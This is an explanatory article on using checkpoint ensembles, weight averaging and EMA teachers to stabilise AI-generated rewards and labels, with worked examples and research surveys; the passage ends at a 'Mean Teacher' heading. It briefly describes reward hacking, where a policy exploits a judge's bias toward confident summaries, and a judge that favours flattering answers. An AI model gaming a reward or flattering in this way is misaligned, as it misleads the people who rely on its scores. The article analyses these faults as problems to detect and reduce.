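# Checkpoint ensembles and temporal averaging as safeguards for AI-generated training signals

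## What does it mean to average an AI's judgments over its own training?

Checkpoint ensembles and temporal averaging are methods for combining versions of one neural network from different points in its training into a single output. Machine-learning researchers have long used them to make a model's predictions more stable. Developers now train many AI models on scores, labels and preferences generated by AI, often by an earlier copy of the model being trained or by that model itself. If these judgments are unreliable, training passes the errors on to the model. Averaging over time is one proposed way to make the judgments more reliable.

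A neural network consists of numerical weights, which training changes in many small steps. Engineers save a copy of the weights every few hundred or few thousand steps. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that they can load and query later.

Neighbouring checkpoints can disagree on many questions. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked language models of seven sizes, up to 13 billion weights, through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scores rose over the long run but kept fluctuating, and answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong well after the early phase. Larger models did not reliably switch less often. Labels taken from a single checkpoint therefore depend partly on what the model has learned and partly on the step at which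 it happened to be saved.

Averaging ought to cancel mistakes that come and go. A mistake that every checkpoint makes will survive the averaging, and will look like agreement.

### Where the judgments come from

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the student or, in reinforcement learning, the policy. For some tasks, a program can score answers without any judgment, by running tests on code or comparing a sum with the answer key. Such checkers need a known answer or an exact specification (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*), and much of what people ask of a language model has neither.

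One substitute is a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. To build one, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same question, have people mark the better of each pair, and adjust the network until the preferred answer $a^+$ outscores the rejected answer $a^-$. The standard loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(a^+) - R(a^-)\big),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Absolute scores therefore have no fixed meaning, and a 2.3 from one checkpoint of a reward model need not mean what a 2.3 from the next one does. When a language model marks the pairs instead of people, the procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from AI feedback; Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, surveys its many variants.

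Developers can also skip the separate scoring network and prompt a language model to grade the answer. Such a model is a judge. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for grading against a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The judge returns a verdict $v_i$ of 1 or 0 on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

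With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

Large laboratories now use a model's own judgments to train it. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks that a program cannot easily check. The policy itself grades the answers against rubrics, reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answering, and people supply only a small set of annotations. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with highly robust scoring. Because the judge and the policy share one set of weights, the judge changes whenever the policy does. In the last stage of training, a single student model learns to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialist models on text that the student has generated. Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, says on its Kimi site that its 2025 model K2 acts as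 its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report, and that a judge filters simulated tool-use sessions before they become training data. Both companies keep automatic checks for work that a program can verify.

Voting can make a model's judgments more accurate. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a vote over six verdicts, all from the same model at one point in its training, raised the model's average score on RewardBench from 87.0 to 89.6. RewardBench tests whether a judge prefers the better answer. DeepSeek used the voting judge to give the model feedback on open-ended questions.

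A vote can also replace the judge. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and used the most frequent answer as a pseudo-label, meaning that they treated it as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of the 64 answers, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent without an answer key. The method assumes that agreement indicates correctness. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call such rewards intrinsic because they come from the model alone. They found that these rewards work when the model's initial confidence matches its correctness, and that training can collapse when it does not.

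### One step of training

One example is the question of how many positive divisors 360 has. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. A solver who overlooks the factor of 5 gets 4 × 3 = 12. The votes that follow are invented.

The policy answers ten times. Four answers are 24 and six are 12, so the majority vote makes 12 the pseudo-label, and the six wrong answers earn 1 while the four right ones earn 0. The training algorithm now has to turn these rewards into a push on the weights. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. It compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question:

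$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$, the advantage, measures how much better or worse that answer scored than the others in the group. The update makes every token (word or word fragment) more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. Another term usually penalises the policy for moving far from a reference model. The policy then samples again.

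In the example, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each answer of 12 gets an advantage of +0.82 and each answer of 24 gets −1.22. If the label had been 24, the correct answer, each 24 would have received +1.22 and each 12 would have received −0.82. A wrong label therefore trains the model away from the truth.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a lopsided vote more harmful when the majority is wrong. If nine answers out of ten had been 12, the mean would be 0.9, the standard deviation 0.3, and the lone correct answer would receive −3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, in general, the formula favours questions on which the rewards hardly vary. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but that weakens the training signal on questions the model nearly always gets wrong and occasionally gets right, which may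 be the most useful ones to learn from.

### Four ways to use time

The ten answers above came from the current model alone. Suppose the developer also kept four earlier checkpoints and has each one answer the question ten times.

| Checkpoint | Answers of 24 | Answers of 12 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 (current) | 4 | 6 | 12 |

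The simplest method is to poll the checkpoints, which makes them a checkpoint ensemble. With one vote per checkpoint, 24 wins by three to two; with all fifty answers pooled, it wins by 28 to 22. Either way, the pseudo-label becomes 24, and the update from the previous section changes direction. Polling requires one run of the model per checkpoint and outputs that can be counted or averaged, such as short answers, a judge's yes-or-no verdicts, or (with some care over their scale) a reward model's scores. Nishida and colleagues could apply their voting ensemble only to tasks with a small set of fixed options.

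Weight averaging combines the checkpoints before they answer the question. The developer averages the five sets of weights number by number to get one new model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the five. The new model's answers can't be worked out from the table, so the developer has to run it. It might, for example, answer 24 six times out of ten. The method relies on the checkpoints' weights being close together, so that averaging them has roughly the same effect as averaging the checkpoints' outputs. On the 13-billion-weight model of Nishida and colleagues, one setting of weight averaging raised the overall score from 0.477 to 0.483 and cut the standard deviation across late checkpoints from 0.006 to 0.004. These are small gains in accuracy and steadiness on ordinary tests, and nobody in that study trained a model on the averaged outputs.

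Temporal ensembling stores predictions instead of models. For every training example the developer keeps a running average of what the model has predicted so far. Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020), in *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, give the rule, here with $p_t$ for the share of answers that say 24 at visit $t$:

$$Z_t = \alpha Z_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,p_t, \qquad \text{target}_t = \frac{Z_t}{1-\alpha^t}.$$

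The decay $\alpha$ sets how much of the old average is kept at each visit, and the division corrects for starting at $Z_0 = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the five rows of the table give a target of 52 per cent for 24. With $\alpha = 0.3$, which gives older judgments less weight, they give 47 per cent, and the label changes back to 12. So the choice of decay can decide the label when the judgments are closely split. The method also has practical drawbacks. The store grows with the dataset, and each target changes only once per pass through the data, so it lags behind what the model has learned.

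The fourth method keeps a running average of the weights and uses the resulting model as a teacher, meaning a model whose outputs serve as the student's targets or rewards. After each training step,

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the student's weights and $\theta'_t$ for the teacher's. Since the weight of an old student shrinks exponentially with its age, the average is an exponential moving average, and the model is an EMA teacher. It needs storage for one extra model however long the training lasts, and it absorbs something from every step. At a decay of 0.999 roughly the last thousand steps dominate. Again the vote has to be invented: the teacher answers 24 six times out of ten, and the student, which by itself would have settled on 12, gets 24 as its label.

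Ouali and colleagues describe the purpose as avoiding confirmation bias, in which a model that sets its own targets keeps learning its own mistakes. They also report that over a long enough run, the teacher's weights converge on the student's, and the teacher passes the student's errors back to it.

With the decay at its minimum of 0, the teacher is the current student. At the maximum of 1, the teacher's weights stay frozen at whichever checkpoint the developer picked, so its labels depend on that choice. A teacher frozen at checkpoint 1 labels the question 24 for the rest of training, while one frozen at checkpoint 3 labels it 12.

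### Four faults, and what trust would mean for each

The only problem in the invented votes is random noise. Most of the checkpoints lean towards 24, and two happened to land on the other side. A signal without that noise would be trustworthy in the sense of being accurate, meaning that it would agree with an outside check, such as an answer key, more often than a single checkpoint does. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examined how well tests on small models predict which of two large models will do better, and found that averaging scores over several checkpoints improved those predictions by 2.4 per cent across 30 tasks. This gain was in evaluating models, and the averaging addressed only one of many sources of noise in training.

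Drift differs from noise because the centre of the scores moves. A judge that shares its weights with the policy may score an answer 0.7 in the first week and 0.5 in the third, with the score falling steadily in between. A trustworthy judge would then be a stable one, which gives the same answer the same score at different times. Nishida and colleagues measure instability as the mean absolute change in score from each checkpoint to the next. This measure doesn't distinguish drift from noise, because a score that falls by 0.02 at every checkpoint gets the same value as one that alternately rises and falls by 0.02. Detecting drift requires comparing the first and latest scores for a fixed set of answers. Stability also doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that always answers 12 is perfectly stable.

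Some errors in a judge do no harm until a policy trains against them. For example, a judge might score well-reasoned answers correctly but give a little extra to any answer that ends in a confident summary. This flaw barely affects the scores of ordinary answers, but in reinforcement learning every answer that happens to exploit it gets a higher advantage, and soon all answers end that way. This is reward hacking. To prevent it, the judge needs resistance to optimisation, meaning that its score must still track quality after the policy has had thousands of steps to push the score up. A good result on a fixed test does not establish that. Liu and colleagues conclude from the literature that a reward model's accuracy at telling good answers from bad may not match its usefulness in reinforcement learning, and that models which score each reasoning step can suffer severe reward hacking there.

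The hardest fault to detect is a bias present from the start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from noise by asking which answer would win if the model cast unlimited votes. A sample of ten or sixty-four votes may miss that answer by chance, and more votes reduce the risk. But if that answer is wrong, more votes only make the error more certain. Without outside supervision, the two cases generally look alike, because a wrong majority can be as decisive as a right one.

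If every checkpoint in the table tended to overlook the 5, with only two or three votes for 24 each time, polling would return 12 unanimously, and so would the running average of predictions at any decay. Averaged weights and an EMA teacher would very probably do the same, and there would be no better checkpoint to freeze as a teacher. Wang and colleagues worked with questions that have right answers, so an answer key would expose this mistake at once. The same reasoning should apply to a judge that slightly prefers flattering answers to honest ones from its first checkpoint, though their results do not test that case. Such a judge should be faithful to the values its developers intended, but no answer key exists for those values. Developers can look for the bias only by comparing the judge's verdicts with something outside the training loop, such as people's considered judgments.

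## Which errors can averaging over checkpoints remove?

How much of an error averaging removes depends on how far the checkpoints err together. Suppose $K$ checkpoints of a judge score the same answer, and write the score from checkpoint $i$ as

$$s_i = q + b + e_i.$$

Here $q$ is the score the answer deserves, $b$ is a bias common to all the checkpoints, and $e_i$ is the deviation peculiar to checkpoint $i$, with mean zero and variance $v$. Let any two deviations have correlation $r$, so that $r = 0$ means unrelated mistakes and $r = 1$ means identical ones. The variance of the average deviation is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $K^2$. There are $K$ variances of size $v$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of size $rv$, which gives

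$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{Kv + K(K-1)\,rv}{K^2} = v\left[\,r + \frac{1-r}{K}\,\right].$$

With ten checkpoints and a correlation of 0.2, the bracket is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, so averaging removes 72 per cent of the variance. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, so averaging removes only 18 per cent. Adding more checkpoints then hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below $rv$, and even a thousand checkpoints would leave 80 per cent of it. Ten judgments with a correlation of 0.8 reduce the variance only as much as about 1.2 independent ones would.

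The expected squared error of the average is the squared bias $b^2$ plus the variance above, and averaging more checkpoints does not reduce $b^2$. Suppose a judge overrates flattering answers by 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. One checkpoint then has an expected squared error of 0.02. Averaging ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.2 reduces it to 0.0128, of which 0.01 is the squared bias.

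Unlike averaging scores, taking a majority vote amplifies whichever side is ahead. If eleven checkpoints err independently, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time when each checkpoint is right with probability 0.6, but only 25 per cent of the time when that probability is 0.4. Voting therefore improves labels on questions that most checkpoints get right and worsens them on the rest.

### What an exponential moving average contains

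Substituting the update rule of an EMA teacher into itself $n$ times gives

$$\theta'_n = \alpha^n\,\theta'_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\alpha^k\,\theta_{n-k}.$$

The coefficients add up to 1. The student from $k$ steps ago has the coefficient $(1-\alpha)\alpha^k$, which halves every $\ln 2/(-\ln\alpha)$ steps, or roughly $0.69/(1-\alpha)$ when the decay $\alpha$ is close to 1. After $n$ steps, the starting model has the coefficient $\alpha^n$.

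| Decay | Half-life in steps | Starting model's share after 100 steps | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 69 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | about 690 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | about 6,900 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

These shares understate the influence of the starting model, since every later student also grew out of it. If the teacher begins as a copy of the student and $\Delta_j$ is the change that training makes to the student at step $j$, the same average becomes

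$$\theta'_n = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(1-\alpha^{\,n-j+1}\right)\Delta_j.$$

An exponential moving average (EMA) teacher is in effect the student with most of its recent changes held back. It contains the starting weights in full and old changes almost in full. At a decay of 0.999, the teacher includes 0.1 per cent of the latest change and half of the change made about 690 steps earlier. If the starting model has a fault that no update corrects, the teacher has it too, whatever the decay.

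Which fluctuations the teacher smooths away depends on how long they last compared with the half-life. Suppose that a student's deviations $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$, and that the teacher's score is the moving average of the students' scores. The fraction of the variance that survives is then

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{1+\alpha\rho}{1-\alpha\rho}.$$

With a decay of 0.999, averaging leaves 9 per cent of the variance of a fluctuation with a half-life of 69 steps, and 91 per cent if the half-life is 6,900 steps. A judge that becomes too lenient for a few dozen steps will therefore barely affect the teacher, but several thousand steps of excessive leniency will shift it substantially.

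Averaging delays a steady trend but doesn't remove it. If the student's weights move at a constant speed, the teacher follows $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ steps behind, which is 999 steps at a decay of 0.999. The distance between the two is this lag times the speed. Developers usually shrink the updates towards the end of training, so both the speed and the distance fall towards zero.

*Dual Student* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared a student and its EMA teacher with a pair of networks trained from different random starting weights. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with most of the labels withheld. During training, the distance between the student and its teacher approached zero in both weights and predictions, while the independent pair stayed clearly apart. The paper also gives an example of an image that the student with the EMA teacher misclassified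 and never corrected, whereas one of two independently started students soon learned the right class from the other.

They built their method on such pairs, with each student teaching the other only on images where its own predictions are stable. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, they report that the error rate fell from 16.84 to 12.39 per cent. The stability rule is part of the method, so the fall can't be credited to independence alone.

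### When averaged weights behave like averaged outputs

The calculation for the EMA assumed that a teacher with averaged weights gives the average of the students' scores. A network is not a linear function of its weights, so this needs justifying. Let $f(\theta)$ be the score that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to some answer, and let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the checkpoints' weights. Expanding $f$ around $\bar\theta$ and averaging over the checkpoints gives

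$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i f(\theta_i) \approx f(\bar\theta) + \frac{1}{2K}\sum_i (\theta_i-\bar\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply $f$ curves. The first-order term has dropped out because the deviations from an average add up to zero. Averaging weights therefore matches averaging outputs as long as the checkpoints lie close together or $f$ curves little between them.

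*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) extends this to the expected error of a model with averaged weights. That error consists of a single member's bias, a single member's variance divided by the number of members, a covariance term for mistakes that members make together, and a locality term that grows with the distance between the members' weights and their average. The first three terms also appear in the formula for polling, and merging the models into one adds the locality term.

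Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a network that computes a different function, even when the original two compute the same one. For example, a network with one input $x$ can have two hidden units that output $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$. It returns the first minus the second, which is always $x$. Swapping the two units along with their connections gives a second network that also returns $x$. But the swap turns each weight of 1 into −1 and each weight of −1 into 1, so the averaged weights are all zero. The averaged network therefore returns 0 for every input, whereas averaging the two networks' outputs would return $x$.

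Networks that start from different random weights arrange their units in different orders, and averaging their weights can greatly reduce accuracy. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained sets of five image classifiers and averaged the weights of each set in random proportions. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 72 percentage points less accurate than the networks themselves when the networks had started independently, but 1.5 points more accurate when they were five checkpoints of a single run. From some point early in training, the checkpoints of one run share a basin, which is a region of weights where the loss stays low.

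The gain of 1.5 points comes from the curvature term. If $f$ is now the loss, and two checkpoints sit on opposite sides of a valley, the average of their weights lies nearer the bottom than either. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this shape in the later part of language-model pretraining. On the straight line between two neighbouring checkpoints of a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model, the loss was lowest near the middle. When the researchers averaged eight checkpoints at a time, the loss fell steadily along the line from an older average to the next one. They conclude that ordinary training bounces between the sides of the valley while slowly moving down it, and that averaging cancels the bouncing but keeps the downward movement.

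They also report that, in models of up to 2 billion weights, more than 94 per cent of the variance among five consecutive averages lies along a single direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, and weaker than the loss curves, because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight checkpoints. An undirected random walk with no valley, in a space with that many dimensions, would put about 96 per cent of the variance along one direction under the same averaging, and about 65 per cent without it.

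Weight averaging therefore doesn't remove changes that move the model along the loss valley. In pretraining, these changes are mostly improvements. But if a judge keeps changing during reinforcement learning, the change its checkpoints share could just as well be growing leniency.

### How much the checkpoints of one run disagree

How much averaging helps depends on the correlation $r$, which no study here reports directly for a language model's judgments. The nearest evidence compares checkpoints from one run with separately trained networks. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, studied why averaging the predictions of separately trained networks works so well. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared predictions within and between runs. Checkpoints from the same run made similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. Networks from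 different random starts disagreed much more.

They then tested the classifiers on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from their training. Five separate networks scored 0.384 on a measure of how widely their predictions spread around their mean, while five snapshots of one run scored 0.153. The snapshots therefore provided a much weaker check on one another on unfamiliar inputs, where such a check would be most useful.

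Lion and colleagues measured how much the difference reduces accuracy. They trained a network in the usual way, then kept training it at a constant step size, saving a checkpoint each time it had trained for the length of another full run. Five such checkpoints took as much computing as training five separate networks. As an intermediate case, they branched five runs from the same early checkpoint and gave each the data in a different order. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, with the members' predictions averaged.

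| Image set | One network | Five checkpoints of one run | Five branches of one run | Five separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01 | 94.00 | 94.17 | 94.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44 | 74.95 | 75.92 | 78.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36 | 58.36 | 59.83 | 62.85 |

Checkpoints from a single run gave about 70 per cent of the gain from separate networks on the easy dataset, and about a third on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The branches did better than the checkpoints throughout, but still gained less than separate networks that shared only their data.

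The limit seems to come from how training explores a basin, not from the basin itself. When Lion and colleagues trained networks inside one basin to imitate separately trained ones, the resulting ensemble closed much of the gap. But this method required training the separate networks first.

Checkpoints of a language model in pretraining are much closer together than that. Nishida and colleagues, whose averaged 13-billion-weight model was mentioned in the previous section, used a model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code, saved about every thousand steps. They compared averaging the weights of the last 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints with taking a vote among the same checkpoints' answers, and measured the effect over the final fifth of training. Weight averaging raised multiple-choice scores from 0.507 to as much as 0.518 and question-answering scores from 0.579 to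 as much as 0.592, but left reading comprehension at about 0.82. Both methods made individual answers change less often, especially when they combined more checkpoints. Voting reduced these changes more than weight averaging did, though it raised mean scores less.

The standard deviation of the overall score fell from 0.006 to 0.004, which allows a rough estimate of $r$. Under the formula, averaging ten or twenty checkpoints would produce this drop if their fluctuations had a correlation of about 0.4. The figures are so coarsely rounded that any correlation from 0.2 to 0.65 would fit. The estimate is also for a total score, in which the errors on thousands of questions partly cancel. Errors on a single question could be much more strongly correlated across checkpoints.

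Nishida and colleagues also prove that a moving average of the scores fluctuates no more than the scores themselves, measured by the mean absolute change between neighbouring checkpoints. Averaging does not always reduce the fluctuation. It doesn't help when a score drifts steadily, but a score that alternately rises and falls by equal amounts becomes constant with a window of two checkpoints. They extend the result to voting by treating the expected score of a vote as the mean score of the voters, which is not true in general, as the example with eleven checkpoints showed. The steadiness of the votes is therefore supported more by experiment than by proof.

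Developers of large models already use weight averaging for this purpose. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, weighted toward the later ones. The checkpoints are only 25 training steps apart, and the report describes the average as consistently stronger than any one of them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) tracked the effect on 12 benchmarks throughout pretraining. Averaging recent checkpoints added 2 to 4 points while the step size stayed constant, but the advantage faded once the developers began to shrink it.

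That result helps to identify the error as noise from large training steps. Large steps make the weights bounce between the walls of the loss valley, and both shrinking the steps and averaging the checkpoints remove this noise. A judge taken from the end of a run that finished with small steps may have little of it left to remove. Consistent with this, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared 22 averaged models with the checkpoint already selected and concluded that averaging was not a decisive source of additional capability.

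### Correct answers that later checkpoints lose

Noise in the weights is one kind of error that comes and goes. A model can also learn to solve a problem and later lose the ability, in which case an earlier checkpoint knows something that the current one does not. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, some by reinforcement learning and some on worked solutions. They counted the benchmark questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly and the last one got wrong. Depending on the model and the test, this was between 6.4 and 56.1 per cent of all questions. (The abstract calls these shares of the final errors, but the definition of the measure divides by all the questions.)

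The highest figures come from GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, and guessing explains much of them. A model that guessed at random at all eight checkpoints would get 90 per cent of the questions right at least once and 25 per cent right at the end, so it would appear to have forgotten 65 per cent of the test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a correction for comparisons between two models. If accuracy is $a$ before training and $a'$ after it, on questions with $k$ options, the expected share of questions that flip from right to wrong by luck is

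$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a').$$

With four options and 34 per cent accuracy both times, that is nearly 15 per cent of the questions, even if the model has forgotten nothing. After correcting for this, they found low to moderate forgetting in most of the widely used training pipelines they examined.

Lucky guesses matter much less on mathematics problems that ask for a worked-out answer. Li and colleagues counted the problems that their 7-billion-parameter model failed after reinforcement learning but that some earlier checkpoint had solved. The share was 15.8 per cent in one problem set and 19.0 per cent in a harder one. But they took only one answer from each checkpoint, so a problem that the model solved half the time throughout training would very likely count as forgotten if the last attempt failed.

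Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, deal with this by sampling many answers to each question at each checkpoint. If $m(q,t)$ is the success rate on question $q$ at checkpoint $t$, they define the unrecovered loss as the average over questions of

$$\max_{\tau\le t} m(q,\tau) - m(q,t),$$

the distance between the best rate so far and the present one. The improvement since the start of training equals the gains that the model reached at some point minus this loss. For a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, training on competition mathematics produced gains of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, which left 10.7. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so part of the loss is probably an artefact. Much of it seems to be real, because a change in training reduced it: when the researchers mixed earlier correct solutions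 back into the training data, the loss fell to 4.5 points and the final success rate rose from 34.4 to 41.3 per cent.

Models lose solutions they had already learned partly because of how group relative policy optimisation computes advantages. When all the sampled answers to a question are correct, every advantage is zero, and the question has no influence on the update. Other questions continue to change the weights, and nothing in the update protects the solved one. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested problems that a model had earlier answered only correctly. In 269 of 1,275 such checks, or 21 per cent, the model now gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. In ordinary training, accuracy on held-out problems levelled off after about a hundred steps while the number of lost problems kept rising. The model was losing old solutions about as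 fast as it found new ones.

The order of the training data also matters. Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model on them, once in the original order and once shuffled. In all six combinations of model and task, the original order led to more unrecovered loss. The difference was largest on coding problems, where the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

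An average over time should be able to recover some of these answers. Li and colleagues gave each problem 64 attempts, either all from the final checkpoint or spread evenly over eight checkpoints, and took the most frequent answer. Spreading the attempts raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13 to more than 21 per cent. That competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is two or three problems, but accuracy also rose by more than 7 points on each of two other competition sets.

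In a second comparison, votes spread over three checkpoints beat votes spread over the final checkpoint and two unrelated models by 4 to 9 points. The unrelated models presumably made more varied mistakes, but they were probably also weaker at these problems, in which case the variety did not make up for it. The quality of each judge matters as well as the correlation, but the formula assumes that all the judges are equally good.

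Weight averaging recovers much less than drawing answers from different checkpoints. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and compared several ways of reusing its checkpoints. The best single checkpoint scored 42.1 and 34.8 per cent on two question sets. A plain average of the weights scored 42.5 and 35.1, and an exponential moving average scored 42.8 and 35.5. Drawing answers from different checkpoints, as Li and colleagues had done, scored 44.6 and 37.1. Harmon and colleagues likewise found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

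In pretraining, weight averaging raised scores more than voting did. This is most likely because neighbouring pretraining checkpoints are noisy versions of one model, while checkpoints from across a reinforcement learning run have somewhat different abilities. Averaging the weights would then suit the first case but blur the abilities in the second. Nobody has tested both methods side by side in both settings, so this explanation is a guess.

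An answer key or a program supplied the rewards and the final scores in all these experiments on forgetting. The experiments show that earlier checkpoints contain correct answers, but not whether a model could identify those answers without the key or program. The largest experiment suggests that it often could not. Bian and colleagues saved a hundred checkpoints from one run. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, while 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three of the hundred. A correct answer that only three checkpoints give will normally lose a vote to a wrong answer that the others share.

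Their own method avoids this by using the answer key. It picks the earlier checkpoint that solves the most tasks the current model fails, and trains the current model to imitate that checkpoint only on problems where it does better according to the key. This gave the highest scores in the comparison, 45.4 and 37.9 per cent. However, in a question-by-question count, a related model regained 60 of 2,000 questions but lost 45 others.

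## What did earlier work on time-averaged training targets find?

In 2016, researchers in image recognition began training networks on averages of the networks' own past outputs, because photographs were cheap to collect but people had to be paid to label them. Learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones is called semi-supervised learning. In its oldest form, self-training, a model labels the unlabelled examples itself and then trains on those labels. A language model that grades its own answers is in much the same position, except that the image classifier also has some labels from people.

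### Temporal ensembling

In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) started from a method they called the Π-model, which does no averaging over time. The network processes each image twice, with different random shifts and flips and with different units switched off at random (dropout). The loss penalises the difference between the two predictions. A shifted photograph of a horse still shows a horse, so this penalty can train the network without a label.

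The Π-model uses one random evaluation as the target for another, so the target is noisy. Temporal ensembling instead uses a running average of past predictions. In each pass through the data, the network makes one prediction $z_i$ for every image $i$ as it trains. At the end of pass $t$, the algorithm updates the stored average $Z_i$ by the rule given earlier and divides it by $1-\alpha^t$ to get the next target $\tilde z_i$.

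Laine and Aila set the decay $\alpha$ to 0.6. Since $Z_i$ begins at zero, its class probabilities sum to only 0.4 after one pass. Dividing by $1-0.6$ brings the sum to 1. After two passes the sum is 0.64, which is $1-0.6^2$, and the correction soon becomes negligible.

For a batch of $n$ images, the loss is $\ell_{\text{label}} + w(t)\,\ell_{\text{cons}}$, with

$$\ell_{\text{label}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled } i}\log z_{i,y_i}, \qquad \ell_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \tilde z_i - z_i\rVert^2.$$

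Here $C$ is the number of classes, and $z_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to the human-provided label $y_i$. The first term rewards correct answers on the labelled images. The second, the consistency loss, penalises any departure from the averaged target on all images, labelled or not. Its weight $w(t)$ is zero in the first pass, when no targets exist yet, and climbs slowly over the first 80 of 300 passes. Halfway through this ramp-up, it has reached only 29 per cent of its final value. Laine and Aila found the slow ramp-up very important, because with a faster one the network easily got stuck in a degenerate solution that did not classify the images meaningfully.

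Each target changes only once per pass through the data because the prediction used to update it is made when the network trains on that image. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images in batches of 100, a pass takes 500 steps. With half a million images it takes 5,000, and by then the target reflects a much older version of the network.

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a network trained on the labels alone had an error rate of 34.85 per cent. The Π-model reduced it to 12.36 per cent and temporal ensembling to 12.16 per cent. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the corresponding error rates with 500 labels were 31.59, 6.65 and 5.12 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from training the network to give consistent answers, and averaging over time added comparatively little. The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly understates the benefit of averaging, because temporal ensembling has to flip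 the images independently in each pass, which raised the error rate by about half a point in the paper's measurements.

Laine and Aila also gave part of the SVHN training set random labels. Accuracy fell sharply with ordinary training, but temporal ensembling lost almost nothing when half the labels were random and stayed above 90 per cent accuracy when 80 per cent were. This tolerance may not extend to a model with an unreliable judge, because the errors here were random and so spread evenly over the classes. Even when 80 per cent of labels are random, at least a fifth of the images of a 7 still carry the label 7, while each wrong digit accounts for less than a tenth. Laine and Aila's explanation depends on this surplus. They argue that consistency groups similar images into clusters, and the surplus of correct labels gives each cluster the right label. They did not run the Π-model in this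 test, so the results don't show how much of the tolerance came from averaging over time.

### Mean Teacher

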